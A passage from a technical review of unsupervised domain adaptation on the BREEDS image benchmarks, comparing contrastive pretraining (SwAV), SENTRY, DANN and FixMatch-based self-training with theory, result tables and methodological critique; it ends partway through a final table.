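The source classifier still labels every source image correctly, but it gets every target image wrong. A fourth feature would not correct these errors, because a target dog would still score higher as a cat than as a dog.

Backgrounds could cause this with real photographs. If the source photographs show dogs on grass and cats on sofas, and the target photographs show the reverse, crops that miss the animal link the target dogs to the source cats. A complete reversal is unlikely in BREEDS because both domains come from ImageNet, but it could occur for some pairs of subclasses.

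A milder problem arises when α is larger than γ but β is not. With probabilities of 0.20 for a change of domain, 0.05 for a change of class and 0.15 for both, the encoder drops the domain pattern and keeps the class pattern and the crossed one. The source classifier relies on both, since both separate the source dog from the source cat. It still classifies the target images correctly, but with a margin of only 0.11, compared with 0.61 for the source images. In this small example, the condition on α determines whether the labels transfer, and the condition on β affects the size of the target margin.

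Garg and colleagues, who combine contrastive learning with pseudo-labelling, doubt that β exceeds γ in general. If the background perfectly predicts the label in the source and the alterations don't hide it, source dogs and source cats may share hardly any views, so β is close to zero. If backgrounds vary freely in the target, γ is not close to zero. In that case, they expect a linear classifier on contrastive features to transfer badly because it will rely on the background.

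This seems to happen on at least one dataset, iWildCam, a collection of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in different places. *Connect Later* (2024) estimated the links in this dataset and found γ larger than β. Contrastive pretraining helped far less on it than on the tissue images of Camelyon. On Living-17, by contrast, Shen and colleagues' estimates satisfy both conditions.

### From four images to many

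Theorem 1 extends the example to r classes with n images each in both domains. A random graph links each pair of images with probability ρ, α, β or γ, depending on whether they share both class and domain, only class, only domain or neither. The encoder produces r + 1 features, which is 18 for Living-17: one constant, one for the domain and sixteen to distinguish the seventeen classes.

If ρ is larger than α and β, both of these are larger than γ, and n is large enough, then with a probability of at least 99.9% the classifier trained on source features has a target error of at most

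C × poly(r) / (η⁴ × (min(α, β) − γ)² × n).

Here C is an unspecified constant, poly(r) is a polynomial in the number of classes, and η sets how strongly training discourages large weights in the last layer. The target error shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, and it shrinks faster if alterations that change one thing are much more common than those that change two. A companion result shows that a linear classifier on the same features can also identify the domain with an error that shrinks towards zero.

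The proof starts from the average graph, whose eigenvectors follow the same four patterns as in the example. The difference between a randomly drawn graph and the average becomes relatively small as n grows, so the features and the classifier change little.

The theorem helps identify which links matter, but its bound is very loose for an actual dataset. It requires η to be below (α − γ)/(8rρ). With 17 classes, and α − γ equal to a tenth of ρ, η must be below about 0.0007, which makes 1/η⁴ more than three trillion. Living-17 has about 2,600 training images per class and domain, so unless the unspecified factors are tiny, the theorem doesn't rule out any error rate there.

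The random graph is also a poor model of real photographs, and Shen and colleagues call their setup "highly stylized". It treats all images of a class and domain as interchangeable, so a papillon on a cushion and one leaping over a hurdle are equally likely to be linked to a given Pekinese. It also links every pair of classes in the same way, although dogs surely share more views with wolves than with crabs.

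Shen and colleagues' conditions on the links are in one respect easier to satisfy than those in Cai and colleagues' label-propagation theory. Label propagation requires that very few images share a view with an image of another class, but the Great Pyrenees and the white wolf, both in the target of Living-17, may well share many. In Shen and colleagues' model, such links only raise β, and the result can hold even when β is larger than α. The result depends instead on whether the Great Pyrenees have more in common with the source dogs than with the source wolves.

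The model also predicts that class and domain should lie along different directions in real features. Shen and colleagues tested this on Living-17 using SwAV features. They trained one linear classifier to recognise a class among source images, another to recognise it among target images, and a third to tell source from target. Then they compared the classifiers' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between class and domain weights was below 0.02, but two unrelated directions among a ResNet-50's 2,048 features would typically score about 0.02 as well. The similarity between the source and target classifiers for the same class, 0.40, is far more informative. It means that the features that identify a dog in source images overlap substantially, but not completely, with those that identify a dog in target images.

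Several later papers build on this graph of links. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives its guarantees by assuming that the images of each class form one connected graph. For "dog", this would require a chain of shared views from any bloodhound to any papillon. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) points out that earlier work implicitly assumed there were no links between different classes. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) uses Shen and colleagues' four kinds of link to analyse new alterations.

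### SENTRY, the strongest competitor

Shen and colleagues compared SwAV with DANN and with a form of pseudo-labelling by Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *SENTRY*. FixMatch trusts a guess if the network is confident. SENTRY ignores confidence, which is unreliable under a distribution shift, and checks whether the guess survives alterations of the image. For each target image:

1. The network predicts a label for the original image and for three randomly altered views.
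2. If at least two of the three views get the same label as the original, SENTRY counts the image as consistent. Training then makes the network more confident on one of the agreeing views.
3. Otherwise the image counts as inconsistent, and training makes the network less confident on one of the disagreeing views.

Confidence here means low entropy. The entropy of a prediction is Σₖ p(k) log(1 / p(k)), which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely.

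Suppose the network labels a papillon "dog" and labels its three views "dog", "dog" and "fox". SENTRY treats the image as consistent and makes the network more confident about one of the views labelled "dog". If the network labels a Great Pyrenees "wolf" and its views "dog", "wolf" and "dog", SENTRY treats the image as inconsistent and makes the network less confident about one of the views labelled "dog", even though that label is correct. SENTRY doesn't determine which of the conflicting labels is correct. If the network labels the original and all three views "wolf", SENTRY reinforces the mistake, as other kinds of pseudo-labelling do.

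SENTRY uses two further methods to keep its predictions from concentrating on a few labels. It samples target images so that their current pseudo-labels are balanced, and it rewards variety among its recent predictions. Both methods suit BREEDS because its classes are balanced.

Prabhu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a shift from clip art to sketches. Raising confidence on all target images gave an accuracy of 68.8%. Raising it only on consistent images gave 77.7%, and also lowering it on inconsistent ones gave 79.5%. Consistency was a decent but far from perfect guide to whether a prediction was correct. The network was right on 75 to 80% of the images that passed the check and wrong on a similar share of those that failed. Using target labels instead of consistency to identify correct predictions raised accuracy to 86.3%.

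They also warn that such methods depend heavily on their starting point, which is consistent with SENTRY's poor scores in RLSbench, where it was trained from scratch.

### Results on Living-17 and Entity-30

All networks in Shen and colleagues' comparison were ResNet-50s with no pretraining on outside data. Standard training ran for 500 passes through the source data. DANN and SENTRY started from the resulting network and ran for another 400. SwAV trained for 400 passes on unlabelled images from both domains, followed by 100 on the labelled source images. On Living-17 those 100 passes fine-tuned the whole network, but on Entity-30 they trained only the last layer because of that dataset's size.

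Each baseline also has a version with strong augmentation, meaning the same crops, flips, colour changes and blurring that SwAV uses. These are the target accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Living-17 | Living-17, strong augmentation | Entity-30 | Entity-30, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.2 | 63.3 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| DANN | 65.6 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| SENTRY | 75.5 | 74.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
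| SwAV | – | 75.1 | – | 62.0 |

SwAV beats standard training with the same augmentation by 11.8 points on Living-17 and 9.5 on Entity-30, so augmentation alone cannot explain the gain. The gain also does not depend on the details of SwAV, since MoCo-V3, another contrastive method, reached 74.9% on Living-17 and 63.0% on Entity-30.

The ranking at the top is less clear. On Living-17, SENTRY leads SwAV by 0.4 points, or 7 of the 1,700 test images, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. On Entity-30, SwAV leads the better version of SENTRY by 3.1 points. With 6,000 test images, that is more than sampling error would normally produce, but Shen and colleagues report only one figure per method, so the gap could still reflect variation between training runs.

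Hyperparameter selection favoured the baselines. Shen and colleagues chose the learning rates of DANN and SENTRY by accuracy on the target test images (oracle selection). For SwAV they used only the pretraining loss on Living-17, then kept nearly the same settings everywhere. Someone without target labels could therefore have reproduced the SwAV result but might have missed the best SENTRY run. The baselines' advantage was probably modest, since they tried three learning rates for SENTRY and two for DANN, but it makes SwAV's scores more impressive.

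### Stopping early and training for less time

The table reports each network as it stood at the end of training. This turns out to hurt SENTRY. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues also report what happens if training stops at the point of highest source accuracy, which requires no target labels, or at the point of highest target accuracy, which is oracle selection again. A further comparison shortens the standard training that comes first, so that every method has about as many passes as SwAV. In this table, the number before the slash is for Living-17 and the number after it for Entity-30:

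| Method | End of training | Stopped by source accuracy | Stopped by target accuracy | Fewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTRY | 75.5 / 56.1 | 79.2 / 63.5 | 79.9 / 64.1 | 60.7 / 54.7 |
| SENTRY, strong augmentation | 74.5 / 58.9 | 76.1 / 61.6 | 77.2 / 64.1 | 69.1 / 56.6 |
| DANN | 65.6 / 57.5 | 67.4 / 53.3 | 69.6 / 59.1 | 65.7 / 55.9 |
| DANN, strong augmentation | 71.3 / 57.5 | 70.1 / 53.7 | 73.2 / 57.8 | 68.1 / 56.0 |
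| SwAV | 75.1 / 62.0 | – | – | 75.1 / 62.0 |

When early stopping is based on source accuracy, SENTRY beats SwAV by 4.1 points on Living-17 and 1.4 on Entity-30. Shen and colleagues write that, even with early stopping, only DANN with strong augmentation outperforms SwAV. This holds for their average on DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other styles, but not for either BREEDS task.

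This is a reasonable way to run SENTRY, because anyone with labelled source images can do it. But it doesn't settle the ranking in SENTRY's favour, because the learning rate still comes from oracle selection and SwAV was run without early stopping, which might have improved its results too.

SENTRY's accuracy on Entity-30 falls late in training, from a peak of 64.1% to 56.1% at the end, and it loses most of its lead over standard training. Confirmation bias would produce such a decline, as the network's remaining wrong predictions become more confident. Using source accuracy to decide when to stop gives a result within a percentage point of the best possible stopping time.

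For DANN, source accuracy is a much worse guide. On Entity-30, selecting by source accuracy gives a network with 53.3% target accuracy, when one with 59.1% was available. This may partly explain why Shen and colleagues' results disagree with RLSbench, which used source accuracy to decide when to stop training and found DANN slightly worse than standard training on Entity-30. Under the same rule, DANN's lead on Entity-30 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which used strong augmentation for both methods, shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.2. On Living-17, the lead stays large, at 6.8 points.

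With fewer passes, the order changes again. SENTRY drops by 14.9 points on Living-17 and ends up level with standard training. A caption in the paper gives the scores in this comparison as at most 2.5% below the main ones, which is wrong for SENTRY on this task, though a significant fall is acknowledged in the text. SENTRY probably drops because it now starts from a network with 100 to 150 passes of standard training instead of 500, which makes its first guesses worse. It loses only 1.4 points on Entity-30, where the source data are more than three times as large and a hundred passes therefore contain many more training steps.

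The same number of passes can require different amounts of computation, because SwAV processes several crops of every image in each pass, while SENTRY makes predictions for the original and three altered views. The comparison also fixes the amount of training at a level that suits SwAV. Someone with enough time to train SENTRY for its full 900 passes and stop at the highest source accuracy would probably do at least as well as with SwAV.

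Contrastive pretraining and SENTRY perform similarly on these two tasks, and which one leads depends on the stopping rule and the length of training. DANN trails SwAV in every column. SwAV's clearest advantage is that it needed one set of settings, chosen without labels, while SENTRY's result on Living-17 varies by almost 19 points with training length and stopping rule.

The methods can also be combined. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains with a contrastive and an adversarial objective at the same time. The combined method's advantage over other methods is greatest when the network learns its features from scratch, as in the BREEDS comparisons. On standard tests with networks pretrained on a large labelled dataset, a vision transformer scored higher than the combined method.

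### A last layer built from averages

So far the last layer has come from ordinary training on source labels. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of last layer matters a great deal. It distinguishes two properties of features. Linear separability means that a linear classifier can tell the groups apart when it has labels for all of them. Linear transferability means that a linear classifier trained on the source classes also works on the target classes.

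In their illustration, the source contains Brittany dogs and Persian cats, and the target contains bulldogs and tabby cats. If the four groups were placed at random in the feature space, a linear classifier could learn to separate them, but the boundary between Brittanys and Persians might not separate bulldogs from tabbies. For the classifier to transfer, the direction from Persians to Brittanys must be roughly the same as the direction from tabbies to bulldogs. The linear probe in BREEDS was trained on labelled target images, so it tested only whether the classes could be separated.

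HaoChen and colleagues prove that contrastive features can have linear transferability under weaker conditions than in Theorem 1, without assuming a random graph or symmetry between classes. Each group, such as the bulldogs, must be well connected internally and have few links to the outside. Let a be the largest share of links that any image has outside its own group, and let s be the smallest share that any target image has with source images of its own class. They assume that s is at least 8a² and at least eight times the share of links that any target image has with any other source class.

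These links can be very weak. If at most 2% of any image's links leave its group, s has to be at least 0.32%. It is then enough for 0.32% of a bulldog image's links to go to Brittanys, provided that at most 0.04% go to Persians. Links between bulldogs and tabbies only have to stay within the general 2% limit, so β no longer has to exceed γ. A second theorem relaxes the assumption further, requiring it to hold on average over each group rather than for every image.

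The classifier in the proof has no trained last layer. HaoChen and colleagues call it preconditioned feature averaging, and it works like this:

1. Compute the matrix Σ, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all unlabelled images. It records how strongly the features vary in each direction.
2. For each class i, add up the features of its labelled source images and divide by the total number of source images. Call the result bᵢ. When classes are balanced, this is the class average up to a common factor.
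3. Give a new image x the class with the highest value of φ(x)·Σᵗ⁻¹bᵢ, where t is a small whole number.

With t = 1, the matrix has no effect, and the classifier compares the image with each class average. In the first four-image example, the features of the target dog have a product of 1.11 with those of the source dog and 0.39 with those of the source cat, so the classifier labels the target image "dog".

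This works because products of contrastive features approximate the strengths of links. The score for "dog" is roughly the total strength of the links between the new image and all source dogs. When t is larger, the score approximates the chance that a random walk along the links, starting at the new image, is at a source dog after t steps. Multiplying by Σ gives more weight to directions in which the features vary a lot. These tend to be more reliable, since a short list of features can capture only the strongest patterns in the graph. Too many steps would be harmful, because the endpoint of a long walk depends little on where it started.

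HaoChen and colleagues tested this on the two BREEDS tasks with a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained for 800 passes on source and target images, using the spectral contrastive loss. The target accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Last layer | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on source labels | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages (t = 1) | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Class averages with preconditioning (t = 2) | 72.0 | 65.1 |

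All three rows use the same features and source labels, yet target accuracy rises by 17.3 points on Living-17 and 18.7 on Entity-30. The paper doesn't explain how to choose t without target labels, but fixing t at 1, which requires no tuning, already gives most of the gain.

Class averages are less accurate than the linear probe on the source. The probe can use any small difference that separates bloodhounds and Pekinese from the other source animals, while an average can't single out such differences. Many of them presumably don't carry over to papillons. Like Santurkar and colleagues, HaoChen and colleagues gained a lot by replacing only the last layer, but without using target labels.

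The size of the improvement partly reflects a weak baseline. The linear probe's 54.7% on Living-17 is below the 60.2% that Shen and colleagues got from standard training with no target images. Class averages with preconditioning score 3.1 points lower than their SwAV results on Living-17 and 3.1 points higher on Entity-30. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in the contrastive loss, pretraining length and the layer that supplies the features. Applying the averages to SwAV features would show whether the new last layer improves the stronger method, but neither paper reports that test.

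## Pseudo-labelling on top of contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining could give FixMatch a better starting point, so it makes sense to combine them. After contrastive pretraining, the network trains on source labels and then starts to train on its own labels for the target data. Garg and colleagues tested this combination, which they call STOC ("self-training over contrastive learning"), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*.

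### Scores on the four BREEDS tasks

The pretraining method was SwAV, applied to source and target images together. For BREEDS, every network was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, because starting from published ImageNet models would have made it hard to tell how much SwAV contributed.

No step of the procedure required target labels. The researchers chose the learning rate and regularisation strength using accuracy on held-out source data, and used the SwAV loss to decide when to stop pretraining. They left method-specific settings at their originally recommended values. Standard training used the same strong augmentation as FixMatch. The researchers held back a fifth of the target images for the final test, so they never scored a network on images it had pseudo-labelled.

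These are the target accuracies in per cent, with the plain average of the four tasks in the last column:

| Method | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.3 | 45.5 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| FixMatch | 71.3 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| SwAV | 74.1 | 57.0 | 76.6 | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| STOC | 82.2 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

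STOC beats the better of its two components by 8.1 points on Living-17 and by 3.9 to 5.6 on the other tasks. The appendix gives standard deviations of at most 0.3 points for these tasks, so the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. On Living-17, STOC closes roughly two thirds of the gap between standard training and the 92% that Santurkar and colleagues' ResNet-18 achieved on source subclasses.

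The gains from the two methods partly overlap. Over standard training, FixMatch alone gains 10.6 points on average and SwAV alone gains 11.0. If the gains were independent, they would add up to 21.6, but STOC gains 17.1. SwAV presumably already fixes some of the errors on target images that FixMatch would have corrected.

FixMatch's 10.6-point gain here is hard to reconcile with RLSbench, where it beat augmented standard training by only 0.7 points on average. Both studies used the same type of network and much of the same code. Half of the RLSbench target sets contained familiar subclasses, which would cut the gain to about 5 points, and the skewed class proportions would have reduced it further. It is unclear whether these two factors explain the whole difference. This doesn't affect STOC's lead over SwAV and FixMatch, because all three were compared in the same study.

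Cai and colleagues also ran FixMatch from a SwAV network on Entity-30 and reached a similar 72.6%, but with a larger network and a different split. They did not run FixMatch without pretraining, so their experiment could not show what each component added.

STOC costs more than either component, because the pseudo-labelling comes after a full run of pretraining.

### The same combination without a shift

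Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison without any distribution shift. They used only source subclasses, kept 10% of the labels and treated all the training images as unlabelled data. The four-task averages, in per cent, were:

| Method | New subclasses, all source labels | No shift, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.5 | 73.1 |
| FixMatch | 68.1 | 81.0 |
| SwAV | 68.4 | 88.0 |
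| STOC | 74.6 | 88.8 |

Adding FixMatch to SwAV gains 6.1 points on new subclasses but only 0.9 without a shift. The combination, STOC, removes 19% of SwAV's errors under subclass shift and only 7% without it, so the smaller gain may not be fully explained by SwAV having less room to improve at its no-shift accuracy of 88%. On satellite images, FixMatch also added only 1.4 points without a shift, even though SwAV's accuracy was just 43%.

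Pseudo-labelling therefore seems to correct a problem that arises when the labels come from a different domain. SwAV features may be good enough in both cases, but a classifier trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese may use them in a way that does not suit papillons.

### One invariant feature and one spurious feature

Garg and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this idea. It has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, equally common in both domains. Each input consists of two parts:

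- The invariant part predicts the label in both domains. Along one direction, its value is exactly γy, where γ is called the margin. The other directions contain only noise.
- The spurious part predicts the label in the source only. There, each of its d coordinates equals y. In the target, each coordinate is random noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label.

For dogs and cats, the invariant part might be the shape of the face. The spurious part might be a dark muzzle, if the source dogs happened to have one and the source cats did not.

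In their main example, Example 1, γ is 0.5, d is 20 and σ is 1. The invariant part has five dimensions. Standard training weights each direction by how far apart it puts the two source classes. The weight is 0.5 for the invariant direction and √20, or about 4.47, for the spurious coordinates taken together. A target input with y = +1 then gets the score

0.5 × 0.5 + 4.47 × z = 0.25 + 4.47z,

where z is a standard normal variable. The classifier is right if the score is positive, which requires z > −0.056. The general formula is

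target accuracy = Φ(γ² / (σ√d)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For Example 1 this is Φ(0.056), or about 52%. Source accuracy is 100%, and unlimited labelled source data would not change either figure.

### When pseudo-labelling makes things worse

The pseudo-labelling in the model is simpler than FixMatch. The pseudo-label is the sign of the score. Each step changes the weights to reduce the average of exp(−|score|) over target inputs, then rescales them to length 1. The loss is low when scores are far from zero, whether or not their signs are correct.

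In Example 1 this favours the wrong classifier. A classifier that uses only the invariant direction gives every target input a score of +0.5 or −0.5, always with the right sign, and its loss is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. One that uses only the spurious direction outputs noise with a standard deviation of 1 and is right half the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.52, because its scores are larger in magnitude on average.

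Garg and colleagues prove two results about where pseudo-labelling ends up after standard training:

- If σ is at least 1 and γ is at most 1/(2√σ), it converges to the purely spurious classifier, which has 50% target accuracy.
- If γ is at least σ, it converges to the purely invariant classifier, which has 100% target accuracy.

Example 1 is exactly at the boundary of the first condition, so pseudo-labelling lowers its accuracy from 52% to 50%. With σ = 1, the theorem does not cover margins between 0.5 and 1. In simulations, pseudo-labelling switches from failure to success once γ/σ passes a threshold, while standard training improves gradually.

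The invariant classifier is also a local minimum of the loss in Example 1, though not the global one. Pseudo-labelling on the original inputs reaches it only if the first classifier already labels about 90% of the target data correctly, and standard training in Example 1 falls far short of that. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) had already proved that self-training makes a classifier more robust to spurious features if the classifier is accurate enough at the start.

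### What contrastive features change

The model pretrains with Barlow Twins, a relative of SwAV that is easier to analyse. Barlow Twins makes the features of two altered views of an input as similar as possible. It also requires the features to be uncorrelated and of a fixed average size, which stops the network from giving every input the same features. Each alteration multiplies every coordinate of the input by its own random number between 0 and 1. This treats invariant and spurious coordinates alike, so it gives no information about which ones to keep.

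The size requirement has a large effect. Across the pooled data, the spurious direction varies a lot, mainly because all 20 coordinates change together in the source. Pretraining therefore shrinks it. The invariant direction varies little, so pretraining stretches it. If the invariant direction is spread evenly over its five dimensions, the formulas give these values for Example 1, with weights of length 1 throughout:

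| | Original inputs | Contrastive features |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the invariant direction alone, both domains | ±0.50 | ±1.89 |
| Score from the spurious direction alone, source | ±4.47 | ±2.72 |
| Standard deviation of that score, target | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-labelling loss, invariant direction alone | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Pseudo-labelling loss, spurious direction alone | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Target accuracy after training on source labels | 52% | 62% |

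A classifier trained on source labels still relies on the spurious direction, which gives the larger scores in the source, and its target accuracy rises only to 62%. But the invariant classifier now has a much lower pseudo-labelling loss. In Garg and colleagues' simulations, pseudo-labelling from this starting point reaches nearly perfect target accuracy. They also prove a version of this result, but only for target noise above an unspecified threshold, so the simulation is the better evidence for Example 1.

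The model also explains why the combination adds so little when there is no distribution shift. The labelled data then come from the target distribution, where the spurious part is noise, so a classifier trained on them has no misleading feature to learn and pseudo-labelling has little to correct.

This account fits the BREEDS scores less well. In Example 1, pseudo-labelling is useless without contrastive pretraining and very effective after it. On BREEDS, FixMatch adds 10.6 points on its own and 6.1 after SwAV pretraining. Real subclass shift must be closer to the model's easier cases, where standard training already relies substantially on features that carry over. FixMatch also has safeguards that the simple version lacks, such as a confidence threshold and continued training on source labels. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, where pseudo-labelling could change a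 neural network's features, similar safeguards took STOC more than 20 points above contrastive learning alone.

A simpler explanation would be that FixMatch does better after SwAV because more of its initial pseudo-labels are correct. On Living-17, starting from SwAV reduces the share of wrong initial labels from 40% to 26%. The average error is then below the one-third limit in Wei and colleagues' guarantee. This explanation doesn't require any particular feature to be spurious.

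### The probe experiment

To test whether real networks behave like the model, Garg and colleagues froze the features from all four methods and trained two linear classifiers on each set. They trained one on labelled target images, like the probe in BREEDS, and used its target accuracy as the upper limit for those features. They trained the other on labelled source images. The gap between the two target accuracies measures how far a source-trained classifier falls short of that limit.

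The ceiling was about 14 points higher for the two methods with contrastive pretraining than for the two without it. Pseudo-labelling changed the ceiling much less. It mainly narrowed the gap by raising the accuracy of the source-trained classifier, both with and without contrastive pretraining. These results match the model, in which pretraining improves the features and pseudo-labelling improves how the classifier uses them.

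However, these figures are averages over eight datasets, and only four of them are BREEDS tasks. One of the others tests adaptation from synthetic to real images. SwAV tripled the accuracy of standard training on that dataset, so it may account for much of the 14-point rise. The rise was probably smaller on Living-17, where Santurkar and colleagues' ResNet-18 already had a ceiling of 83.4% after standard training. Adding 14 points would bring it to about 97%, which is more than such networks achieve on the subclasses they have labels for.

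With no target labels, STOC classifies 82.2% of the Living-17 target images correctly. This is about the same as the earlier ceiling, which came from a standard network whose last layer was trained on labelled images of the target subclasses, such as papillons and Great Pyrenees.

### Do contrastive features already transfer?

The remaining gap between the two probes seems to conflict with the transfer theorems of HaoChen et al. and Shen et al. Garg et al. conclude that perfect transfer does not hold in practice, and their probes support this for the features they tested.

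The gap that pseudo-labelling closes doesn't refute the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues. The gap may exist only because real augmentations don't provide the links that the theorem assumes. The theorem also concerns their class-average classifier, not a trained linear probe, which did far worse in their own experiment. Some of the gap may therefore come from the way ordinary training sets the last layer.

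Neither paper reports it, but one way to test this would be to put a last layer made of class averages on STOC's contrastive features. If that closed most of the gap, pseudo-labelling would mostly be fixing the last layer, and using more compute than necessary to do it. If FixMatch still added several points, it would be providing a benefit that class averages can't.

### Are new subclasses a case of spurious features?

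Yang and colleagues would put the model and the benchmark in different categories. They define a spurious correlation as one where an attribute is much more common with one label in training but not at test. They classify Living-17 only as attribute generalization, their category for unseen attributes.

The categories can overlap, though, because a missing subclass can easily create a spurious correlation. With only two dog breeds in the source data, any trait that both share and the other source animals lack perfectly predicts "dog" in training. A dark muzzle could be such a trait, but among the target animals, the Great Pyrenees would lack it and Siamese cats would have it.

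Some indirect evidence supports this. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* includes an experiment with a fixed number of training images per class, spread over one to four subclasses. Calibration error rose by 31 points on new subclasses when each class had one training subclass, and by 23 points when it had four. Training subclasses have fewer accidental traits in common when there are more of them. But a new subclass is also more likely to closely resemble one of them, which would also make the increase smaller.

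In other respects the model describes new breeds poorly. Its spurious feature becomes independent noise in each target image, whereas a breed's traits vary little among its members. If Great Pyrenees have a trait that the network associates with wolves, nearly all of them have it. Errors would then cluster by breed, and pseudo-labelling would have few counterexamples within the breed from which to unlearn the association. Unlearning may therefore be harder in reality than in the model.

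The invariant feature is also unrealistic because it has exactly the same strength for every input in both domains, while strawberries and acorns may have no such feature in common. The model's target has no useful features that are missing from the source, but real subclasses can. For example, a papillon's fringed ears are new, and they could help to identify target dogs once a few papillons have the right label.

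Another difficulty is that real networks can stay confident on new subclasses. In Example 1, the average size of the standard classifier's score falls from 4.5 on the source to 0.8 on the target, so new inputs would look unfamiliar. But in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Living-17 fell from 90.1% accuracy on familiar subclasses to 61.4% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 94.0% to 86.0%. Blur, noise and other corruptions lowered a ResNet-50's confidence by 19.0 points, whereas new subclasses that reduced its accuracy by the same amount lowered its confidence by only 8.9 points.

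The study also tested whether the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre could identify new subclasses. On Living-17, an image from a new subclass was farther from its nearest centre than an image from a familiar one 45.6% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. The network therefore seems to represent a papillon as an ordinary example of some known class, often the wrong one, and a confidence threshold will let many such mistakes through. In the theoretical model, by contrast, source and target inputs are easy to tell apart, because the spurious coordinates all agree in one domain and are random in the other.

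The model is best read as showing that two methods can work in combination even when neither works alone. It doesn't establish that spurious features are the main reason networks misclassify papillons.

### Later papers that use BREEDS

Much of the later work with BREEDS addresses other topics, and some of it changes the task. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (2024) trains a ResNet-18 from scratch with the original BREEDS schedule and adds a penalty that arranges features according to the class hierarchy. But its source and target data contain the same fine-grained classes, so its target scores do not measure performance on unseen subclasses.

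*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the BREEDS construction to study conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one. It treats branches of the hierarchy as domains and varies how often each domain occurs at test time. One version has 26 domains of three classes each. This is the milder kind of subpopulation shift because the test data contains no unseen subclasses.

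Like *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, these papers give the learner no unlabelled images of new subclasses, so their scores are not directly comparable with STOC's.

In a recent check on the baseline, *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* reports ResNet-18 scores of 61.4% on Living-17 and 46.5% on Non-living-26, both within about a point of Garg and colleagues' scores for standard training. Newer architectures did no better when trained from scratch on the same data. On Living-17, ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, reached 57.3% on the new subclasses, and a vision transformer reached 42.5%.

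## How much depends on having seen the target subclasses without labels

STOC, which combines contrastive pretraining and pseudo-labelling, correctly classified 82% of the Living-17 target images without any target labels. But its network had already been trained on about a thousand unlabelled photographs of papillons, in both pretraining and pseudo-labelling, so only the particular photographs in the final test were new to it. Recognising papillons without having seen any in training is harder, and runs that differ only in their pretraining images give an idea of how much harder.

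### Source images, target images or both

Shen and colleagues pretrained SwAV on three different sets of unlabelled images and then trained each network on the same source labels. The target accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Images used for pretraining | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training with the same augmentation) | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Source only | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Target only | 70.4 | 60.3 |
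| Source and target | 75.1 | 62.0 |

Contrastive pretraining on source images performs slightly worse than standard training on both tasks, but the difference is within the margin of error. In this experiment, the contrastive objective alone does not help a network generalize from bloodhounds and Pekinese to papillons.

Replacing the source images with target images raises accuracy by 7.7 points on Living-17 and 8.0 on Entity-30. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, because the two sets are about the same size and so the amount of training hardly changes. Training on both sets adds a further 4.7 and 1.7 points, but part of that gain may come from longer training, since twice as many images means about twice as many training steps in the same 400 passes.

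Pretraining on target images alone gives most of the benefit, which is a little surprising given the theory. In the four-image example, the source classifier works on the target because pretraining has linked target dogs to source dogs. A network pretrained only on target images wasn't trained on any bloodhounds, so it can't have learned that link. Yet on Entity-30, where the features stay frozen after pretraining, those learned from target images alone come within two points of those learned from both domains. My best guess is that features learned from papillons also describe bloodhounds because the two breeds have enough in common.

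Links between the domains do seem to matter, however. In another experiment on Living-17, Shen and colleagues varied which images of each domain went into pretraining:

1. For each of the seventeen labels, they trained a classifier to tell augmented source images from augmented target images.
2. They kept the four labels for which this classifier was right more than 70% of the time.
3. They pretrained on the images whose domain the classifier recognised most confidently, and compared this with pretraining on the images it was least sure about and on random subsets of the same size.

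Pretraining on the images classified with the most confidence led to the lowest target accuracy at all five subset sizes, 4 to 16 points below random subsets. A papillon that could pass for a Pekinese is apparently more useful in pretraining than one that couldn't. Lack of variety probably doesn't fully explain the loss, because the images classified with the least confidence are also a narrow selection and led to higher accuracy.

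The second step also helps explain the puzzle about target-only pretraining. For thirteen of the seventeen labels, a ResNet-50 trained to tell the old subclasses from the new ones could not do so reliably after augmentation. If crops of the two sets look that similar, features learned on one should be usable on the other.

### All four tasks, with and without pseudo-labelling

Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison on every BREEDS task. They pretrained SwAV on source images or on both domains, and then either stopped after training on source labels or went on to FixMatch. These target accuracies, in per cent, are averages over repeated runs and differ by up to 0.6 points from the main scores in the same paper:

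| Pretraining images | FixMatch | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 60.2 | 45.4 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
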